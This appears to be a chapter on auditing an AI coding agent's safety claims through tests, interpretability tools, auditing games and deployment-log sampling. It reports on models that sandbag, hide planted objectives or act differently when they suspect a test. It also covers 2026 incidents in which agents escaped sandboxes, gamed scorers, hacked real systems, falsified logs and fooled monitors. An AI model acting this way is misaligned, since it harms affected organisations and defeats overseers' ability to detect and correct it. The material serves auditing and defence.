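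In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor model real system prompts, tools and code. A judge comparing tests with real sessions then mistook the test for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the tasks about as often as before. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, real materials hardly made the test more realistic, because the situation itself suggested a test.

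Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by clues in the environment, such as fake-looking command results, from suspicion caused by the scenario itself. The first kind is avoidable. Their improved setup made ordinary coding tasks nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests. A test that arouses suspicion may still fairly represent a real emergency if the emergency would look equally suspicious, but nobody can confirm this for emergencies that have never happened. Auditors can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its activations, or look for the same failures in logs of real use.

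### What a report on the tests must state

A reader can use a test result only if the evaluator explains how they produced it. OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim, the task content, the exact system (including the harness and safeguards as well as the model), the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for anything that could distort the score. These checks should cover shortcuts, refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers, deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness, and the evaluator should explain how confirmed cases changed the result.

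The International Network also recommends that evaluators report a measure of statistical uncertainty and keep complete logs from both the target and the judge, along with the versions and settings needed to repeat the work. If a model's output includes a claim that the model is being tested, the report should give that finding next to the results and discuss how it affects their validity. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold details that could help attackers or leak into training data.

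Both documents leave out much of what Tiller's auditor needs. The network excludes tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to agents. OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned tendencies. Claim (a) concerns an agent's tendency to do something, so the auditor also has to report how it drew the tasks and from how many customers, what it excluded, how many planted violations its scoring caught, and how often a detector could distinguish the tests from real work.

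Suppose the auditor finds no failures in 29,956 tasks, its scoring catches every planted violation, and a detector identifies 40% of the tests as tests but flags none of the real tasks. The auditor could then report that the result supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, at a detection risk of 5%, if Tiller behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. If Tiller recognised as many tests as the detector did and behaved well in all of them because it recognised them, the same result would support only a failure rate below 1 in 6,000, and claim (a) would remain unproven.

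## Examining the model's internals and training

Two narrower claims replaced claim (b), that training has left Tiller with no conflicting objective. The auditor can check the first against the training records, which show whether any stage rewarded Tiller for a forbidden action. The second requires a search for a conflicting objective, using methods that have found planted ones in at least nine of ten test models. For this search, the auditor needs tools that work on the network itself and needs to know how often those tools succeed.

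### The training record

Tiller's later training stages reward working code. For each bug report, the training software lets the model make several attempts and scores each one. The auditor can write a program that checks every command against the permission settings and lists the attempts that broke them. The auditor then has to work out which of those attempts training reinforced. The raw scores can be misleading, because many training methods reinforce an attempt if it scores above the average for the same task. Suppose three attempts at a bug fail and score 0, and a fourth deletes the failing test without permission and scores 0.4. The average is 0.1, so training makes the deletion more likely, even though 0.4 looks low.

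The auditor should also test the grading software on attempts that contain known violations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a training attempt in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a reusable block of code) although the task forbade macros, and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. A grader that relied on such a line would reward the violation.

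A clean reward record still leaves claim (b) open, because training data can shape a model without any score. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to infer a user's "real" native language from slight cues. They then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. An auditor can search training data for such causes by keyword or by meaning (semantic search), but both methods need a hypothesis about what to look for. A match can explain a conflicting objective that the auditor already suspects, but finding no match is weak evidence that Tiller has no such objective. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the harmful data may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be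 responsible.

If Tiller deletes failing tests in 0.1% of runs at the checkpoint before a training stage and in 2% at the one after it, the auditor knows which stage to examine. The auditor can also compare the two checkpoints' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had another model describe the difference in words. For most of the trained models, the description revealed the secret word. This kind of comparison can show that a stage introduced something related to a conflicting objective, but it can't reveal a conflicting objective that was already present at the earlier checkpoint.

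The chains of thought from training are the easiest part of the record to read. If Tiller wrote that it would delete a test to raise its score, that would be strong evidence against claim (b). Finding no such passages would be weaker evidence for the claim. Anthropic considers Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning a good reflection of its later behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Both can be right, since written reasoning may usually match behaviour and still omit the most important cases. In the macro example, descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations referred to misleading a grader, but its output did not. Larkfield's auditor should also check whether the grading software ever scored the chain of thought, since that could have discouraged Tiller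 from writing about plans to game its tests.

### Tools that work on the network

Apollo Research argues that safety training can suppress the expression of a misaligned goal without removing the model's internal representation of it. If so, auditors might be able to detect the goal in the model's activations even when it doesn't appear in the outputs. At each layer, the activation for one token is a vector h, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long.

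A linear probe turns this vector into a single score:

score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To build a probe, researchers collect the model's activations in two labelled situations, for example after telling it to play an honest character and after telling it to play a dishonest one. A program then adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe's scores separate the two groups. On new text, a score above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. Probes need so little computation that they can run on every token. However, the two groups may differ in more than honesty, and a probe trained on them may detect another difference, such as odd phrasing, and raise false alarms.

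A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … , with most of the a's equal to zero

Researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "recipes with chocolate". The auditor can then look up which features are active when Tiller deletes a test. The dictionary may have no entry for a concept that rarely appeared in the autoencoder's training data, and each label is a researcher's interpretation.

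Steering changes activations instead of reading them. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they state that the model is in a test. They average the difference in activations to get a vector v, and add a multiple of it while the model works:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α suppresses it. If v changes behaviour much more than a random vector of the same size does, the auditor has evidence that v influences what the model does, which a probe can't provide. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders and steering among the methods that need access to only some of a model's layers.

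The newest tools are models trained to describe another model's activations in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built natural language autoencoders, which have two parts. A verbaliser writes a description of an activation h, and a reconstructor uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The idea is that a description must contain much of an activation's information if another model can rebuild the activation from it.

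Both parts start as copies of the examined model. Without further training they produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of text that Claude had written. The reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this stage, and 60–80% after full training. Activation oracles, a related tool, answer questions about an activation. In the researchers' tests, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

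### How far to trust a description

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. One verbaliser, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. These results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, but no similar check exists for claims about the model's reasoning.

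Steering can partly test whether a description of a model's activations is accurate. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had therefore captured, though imperfectly, something that affected the output.

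A description may also add nothing to what a careful reader could learn from the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a reader can solve existing benchmarks for these tools from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed harder tests in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to infer an author's age group, native language or historical period. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the descriptions contained information that the model could not report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone.

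In another of their tests, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Improving the autoencoder raised scores on most of their tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that activation-reading tools were no better than the transcript for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. This limitation matters for claim (b), because the claim that Tiller has a conflicting objective is largely about what it would do in other circumstances.

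The auditor can probably use one verbaliser for Tiller and all ten test models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers, without retraining them, to 12 copies of their base models that hid a secret word. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. An auditor who reads descriptions at only a few positions could easily miss it, and each description takes hundreds of tokens to generate.

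### Blind searches for planted objectives

To find out whether such tools help, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, looks for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the model that scores its outputs during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, in which researchers found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

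Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams with different access investigated the target, and three of them found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success depended crucially on access to the training data. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

AI agents can sometimes find an objective that researchers have planted in a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with such a model, use interpretability tools and run a semantic search of the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs and often fixated on its early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings. A separate agent found seven of ten behaviours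 planted in other models by holding hundreds of conversations with each one, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the documents about the fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder may have worked as a complicated way to search for those documents, and a real auditor often won't know which documents matter.

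Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12–15% of runs. Agents without one found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's descriptions helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a single motive, but didn't help them find many more of those behaviours. The descriptions that revealed the motive came from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a related feature. Descriptions from a later layer included individual biases but not the motive. An auditor of Tiller would have no earlier research to guide the choice of layer and should examine several.

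In the same experiment, agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search every stage. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the fault to be there. Larkfield's auditor should therefore search each stage separately.

### The sandbagging games

A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless a hidden password came before the prompt. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. Two of the benign models had harmless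 quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger.

In the first phase, a blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak, but it also suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not benign.

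Talking with the models had misled the team, because Cedar's errors looked like the genuine mistakes of a weak model, and prompts meant to bring out hidden ability sometimes helped benign models just as much. A probe for deception gave consistently high scores on Cedar, but double negatives also set off probes on Oak and on a benign model. The team couldn't separate the real signal from the false positives, so it gave the probes little weight.

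In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored Cedar's full performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team also cleared one benign model but became less suspicious of Oak, and ended with two of five correct. It ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there, because it can also improve benign models and so give false alarms. One benign model gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

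### White-box tools against conversation

AuditBench allows a larger comparison, with 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

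| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The agent fixes the opening words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. None of these techniques requires access to the model's activations, but auditors can't use them through an ordinary chat window.

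White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On targets with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Some of this drop came from false leads, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other runs, the tools produced the right clue but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. They used Haiku 4.5, which was already a small model at the time, so the 2026 models may do better with the same tools.

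Varied prompting was therefore better than white-box tools at finding a behaviour, and those tools didn't reliably do better than plain conversation. In the Marks game, an agent instead had to explain why the target misbehaved, and an activation-reading model raised the success rate at least fourfold. Because claim (b) is about objectives, the auditor has good reason to use white-box tools, but should begin with a large and varied set of prompts.

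The agents still needed human help, even in easy cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it. They ran Petri on these and two benign models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Given two hours, one researcher correctly classified all five models, while the automated reports alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's scores and summaries flagged the sabotage in nearly every transcript where it occurred, but averaging obscured the evidence because the benign models also behaved erratically. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

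### Suppressing signs of evaluation awareness

Auditors can also use steering to investigate how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. They steer the model away from its representation of being tested and rerun the tests. Worse behaviour would suggest that the original results were too favourable.

Anthropic has suppressed evaluation awareness in several models, with mostly modest reported effects. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage saying that suppression in Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while results on other tests changed little. *Evaluation Awareness* reports similarly limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation in Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 reports a modest effect on deception and important omissions,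 slightly larger than in earlier models. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Anthropic raised two possible interpretations of these results. Opus 4.6 may give real users who attempt misuse more help than the ordinary tests suggest. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case suppressing that suspicion removes a safeguard that would also work in real use. In thezvi's view, it shouldn't be hard to test which is right. An auditor with deployment logs could start by checking whether the model shows the same suspicion when real users attempt misuse.

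When steering against a model's awareness of being tested barely changes its behaviour, the result is reassuring only if the model was aware to begin with and the steering reduced that awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined nine alignment tests from the Opus 4.6 audit. In six, they found almost no sign of awareness even before steering, so there was little to suppress. In the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced signs of awareness in both the model's written output and its internals.

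Their measure of internal awareness also misses some awareness. It labels a transcript "aware" if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens refers to a test. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. It works better for comparing tests with real use. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, even though the model never mentioned a test, in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that such comparisons, together with the steering results, show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

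For Tiller, the auditor should run each tempting scenario normally, with suppression, and with a random vector of the same size. Suppose Tiller deletes a protected file in 0.5% of both the normal and random-vector runs, but in 1.5% of the runs with suppression. The random-vector result rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would raise the deletion rate. If the threefold increase also applied to ordinary tasks, a measured failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would correspond to about 1 in 3,300 with customers, and claim (a) would fail.

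### False alarms when the fault is rare

Suppose the auditor has a probe for deliberate deception that catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of innocent ones. If Tiller deceives its user in 1 of 10,000 tasks, more than 99% of the alarms will be false.

In 1 million tasks, there are 100 real cases, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 999,900 tasks, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

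90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

or about 1 in 112. In general, for a catch rate s, a false-alarm rate f and a share p of real cases, the formula is

correct share = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, the result depends mainly on how f compares with p. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would hardly help.

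Such a probe can still save the auditor a lot of work by cutting 1 million tasks to about 10,100 while keeping most of the real cases. At three minutes each, a person would need roughly 500 hours to read the flagged tasks. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 real cases and 100 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so the second should use different evidence, such as the list of files that Tiller changed.

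The false-alarm rate also depends on how many tokens the auditor checks in each transcript. If a detector gives a false alarm on 1% of tokens and the auditor flags a transcript when any of 50 tokens sets it off, independent errors alone will flag up to 39% of innocent transcripts. Auditors should measure the rate on whole transcripts of ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions. Their measure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

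The problem is just as serious when the auditor judges whole models. Two of the five models in the sandbagging game were sandbagging, and a share that high makes any positive result more likely to be correct. If only one commercial model in 100 had a conflicting objective, and a method flagged 90% of those models and 10% of the rest, about 8% of the flagged models would have a conflicting objective. An alarm about Tiller should therefore start an investigation, and the auditor should report a conflicting objective only if other evidence supports it.

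### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

These success rates are for faults that researchers planted, and faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained in each behaviour explicitly and narrowly, and cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective that emerged over months of varied training might be spread much more thinly. The target in the Marks game was also trained on documents describing the biases it exploited, and a natural fault may have no such documents. Taylor and colleagues say their single demonstration may have worked so well because a password-locked model is easier to restore than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

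Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Taylor's red team trained underperformance directly into the weights, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing. A model that sandbagged after reasoning about its situation might leave a trace in its chain of thought, although it might also adapt to the auditor's methods. Most of the models with planted faults also had extra training to stop them confessing, which a model with a natural fault might not have had.

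Difficulty also depends on how researchers plant a fault. Across the tools in AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of targets to 22.2% for the hardest. An auditor can therefore choose difficult targets and report the results for each kind. Some of the same tools have also found faults that nobody planted, including the mistranslated training examples behind Opus 4.6's changes of language. These cases show that the tools can work outside auditing games, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many faults the tools missed.

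The objection applies much more strongly to successes than to failures. If a method can't find planted objectives, the auditor has no reason to trust its clean result on Tiller. Finding them shows that the method meets a minimum standard, but not how often it would catch natural objectives.

Ten planted objectives is also a small sample. A method that finds the required nine could have a true catch rate as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence. Finding nine would be hard with the methods in AuditBench, where the best average success rate was 58%. A method that finds each objective at that rate has less than a 4% chance of finding nine or more of ten with one attempt at each. The auditor can improve these odds by combining methods and repeating the search, as the parallel agents did in the Marks game.

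Larkfield's auditor divides its staff into builders and searchers who don't share information. The builders plant ten different objectives in copies of Tiller, using example conversations, documents or faulty rewards, and train half of the copies not to reveal them. They also prepare ten copies with harmless quirks, because searchers who flagged every model would otherwise find all ten objectives without showing any skill. The searchers must settle on their methods and standard of proof before they examine Tiller itself. If they find only seven of the ten objectives, the claim about planted objectives fails, even if they find nothing wrong with Tiller.

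## Examining conduct after deployment

Claim (c) is that Larkfield recorded and reviewed every unpermitted action Tiller took in six months of internal use. To test it, the auditor needs logs, alerts, complaints and staff recollections, because behavioural tests and searches of the network show what Tiller might do, not what it did or how people responded.

### Public and internal deployment

Customers use Tiller with the command filter on and a person approving each change, but Larkfield's own engineers may use a newer version with fewer restrictions and with credentials that no customer has. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced future systems to run first inside the companies that develop them, which is already common practice. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Claude Mythos Preview was available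 inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

Public deployment has far more users, some of them hostile, so it probably produces more failures. But a single failure during internal use could do more damage, because the model may be the company's most capable, the safeguards that ship with the product may be off, and a mistake can affect stored weights or the code that trains the next model.

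Outsiders also see much less of a company's internal use of AI than of its public products, which customers can complain about and journalists can buy accounts to test. Even evaluators with good access inside the company may be unable to publish what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment, and Transluce can't publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

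### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release and that few of its staff used. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

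OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

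The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, and in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

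In all these cases the testers had deliberately switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. They are better evidence about the companies' records and how staff used them. Outside stress tests have also found gaps in developers' monitoring.

### Listing every deployment

The auditor's first task is to list every place where Tiller runs inside Larkfield, including training runs, tests and scheduled jobs as well as the coding assistant that engineers use every day. Before July, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in internal coding rather than in research workloads, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. An auditor who sampled only coding sessions would have missed the attack, however many sessions they read.

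Larkfield's managers may not know of every use of the model, so the auditor compares their list of uses with computing bills, active credentials and the request log of the servers that run it. An auditor cannot make this comparison with only the company's own account, which is all Jurkovic and colleagues had when they reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

A company can miss part of its own records even when it searches hard. For its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, but the agent overlooked a set of them that included the fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

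To check how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues used a method any auditor could copy. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts had missing pieces, so they could read only a little over 90% of that activity.

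To test whether the logs are complete, Larkfield's auditor can pick 100 random changes that Tiller made to the company's code and trace each to a logged session. Accountants use the same method when they start from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. If all 100 changes have a logged session, the auditor can be 95% confident that the logs cover at least 97% of such changes. For actions that changed no code, the auditor can check the logs against network records.

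The auditor also has to check whether an agent could have altered the logs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. All the successful cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out that an agent had edited a log without being detected. An auditor should therefore compare Tiller's transcripts with at least one record that Tiller's credentials can't change.

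### How much a random sample finds

Suppose Larkfield's staff ran 200,000 sessions of Tiller in the six months, and that 50 of these sessions each contain one unpermitted action that never reached the incident register. Any one of the 50 would disprove claim (c). If the auditor reads a random share f of the sessions, and its readers notice a share s of the unpermitted actions in them, the chance of finding at least one of k actions is

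1 − (1 − fs)ᵏ

Suppose 50 of 200,000 sessions contain the behaviour an auditor is looking for, and the auditor's readers check a random 1%, or 2,000 sessions. If they never miss the behaviour, their chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If they notice it four times in five, the chance is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. To raise that 33% to 95%, they must read about 7.3% of the sessions, or 14,600, which takes 3,650 hours at 15 minutes each.

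The auditor can estimate s by mixing sessions with known violations into those the readers review. Without that step, the auditor might assume that readers catch every violation, stop at 5.8% of the sessions and overstate its confidence.

If the auditor read 7.3% of the sessions and found no missing actions, that would support the statement that fewer than 50 unpermitted actions are missing from the register. Claim (c) is stronger, because it requires that none are missing. If 10 were missing, the auditor would find at least one only 45% of the time with the same sample. If one were missing, the auditor would find it 80% of the time by reading all 200,000 sessions once, and 96% of the time with a second, independent reading. Sampling can put an upper limit on the number of missing actions, but it can't establish that the register contains every unpermitted action.

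The calculation also assumes that the actions are spread out. If all 50 occurred in five long sessions, a 1% sample would have a 5% chance of including any of them. AISI's incidents were clustered too. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, and most of them were part of a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

Reading a random sample of runs can easily miss rare events. A 1% sample of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that mattered. Affected runs were easier to find in AISI's case because they made up 10 of only 122, so a random sample of 12 would have had about a two-in-three chance of including at least one.

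### Choosing sessions by risk

Auditors can improve these odds by reading more of the sessions where problems are likely. Suppose 10,000 of Larkfield's 200,000 sessions ran with credentials for live services, and 40 of the 50 unrecorded actions took place in them. If the auditor draws a sample of 2,000 from these sessions instead of from the whole set, the chance of finding at least one unrecorded action rises from 33% to 99.9%.

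The findings then come from a group of sessions that the auditor chose because they looked bad. The readers would find about six actions in 2,000 sessions. Applying that rate to all 200,000 sessions would suggest 600 unrecorded actions, 12 times the true number. The auditor can still estimate the total for the group. It has read a fifth of the group's sessions and noticed four-fifths of the actions in them, so it should estimate 6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or about 38 actions, close to the true 40.

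A correction gives the auditor no information about sessions it didn't sample. If the guess about credentials were wrong and only two of the 50 actions were in the chosen group, the chance of finding at least one would be 29%, slightly worse than with the random sample. The auditor should also read some of the other sessions and report the results separately. But even if a random sample of 500 contained no unpermitted actions, the remaining 190,000 sessions could still contain more than 1,000.

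A search for known signs has the same weakness. For the first two visits by Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts selected by looking for traces of the intrusion. The investigators could learn from these how agents attacked Hugging Face, but could not reliably learn what the other agents on the message board were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for use of the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit.

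### Machine readers

No audit team can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so another model has to do most of the reading. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

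The search found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is reassuring for incidents of that kind. But with only four cases, its true catch rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. An action that needed no internet access might also have left none of the signs the first scan looked for.

A model that reads transcripts can adopt the mistakes in them. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read chains of thought, would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim and concluded that nobody was at risk. Checking only the actions might have worked better, since 15 real systems installed the package.

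Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with the AI agents that did most of their reading. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no specific case of deliberate lying but were not confident they would have noticed one. Larkfield's auditor should use a model from another developer to read the sessions, and people should reread a random sample of the sessions the model clears as well as those it flags.

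### From an alert to its outcome

Once a session has been flagged, the auditor follows it to the end. It needs to know whether the action took effect, who saw the alert and when, what they decided, and whether anyone told the people affected. OpenAI's timeline shows why finding the alert is not enough:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an improvised board |
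| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
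| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents' part in the attack |

An audit of the logs in early June could have found both the message board and the internet access, more than a month before the attack. The auditor might not have understood their importance, since OpenAI's staff saw the board in June and let the test continue. A claim worded like Larkfield's would have been true of the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI recorded and reviewed the event, but the reviewers made the wrong decision. Larkfield's auditor should therefore report what reviewers decided in each sampled case and whether the decision was reasonable given what they knew.

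Interviews can explain such decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists staff interviews among the sources internal auditors should use, along with incident records, logs and monitoring systems. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the message board in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of its existence or significance. An auditor who asked both groups about the same alert would have noticed the difference. At Larkfield, the auditor can ask each person on call to describe the last alert they dismissed, and then look up that alert.

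OpenAI has since set itself stricter rules. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. OpenAI also calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that calculation knowing what to look for. An outside auditor can check the 30-minute rule more easily, by planting a known action and timing the response.

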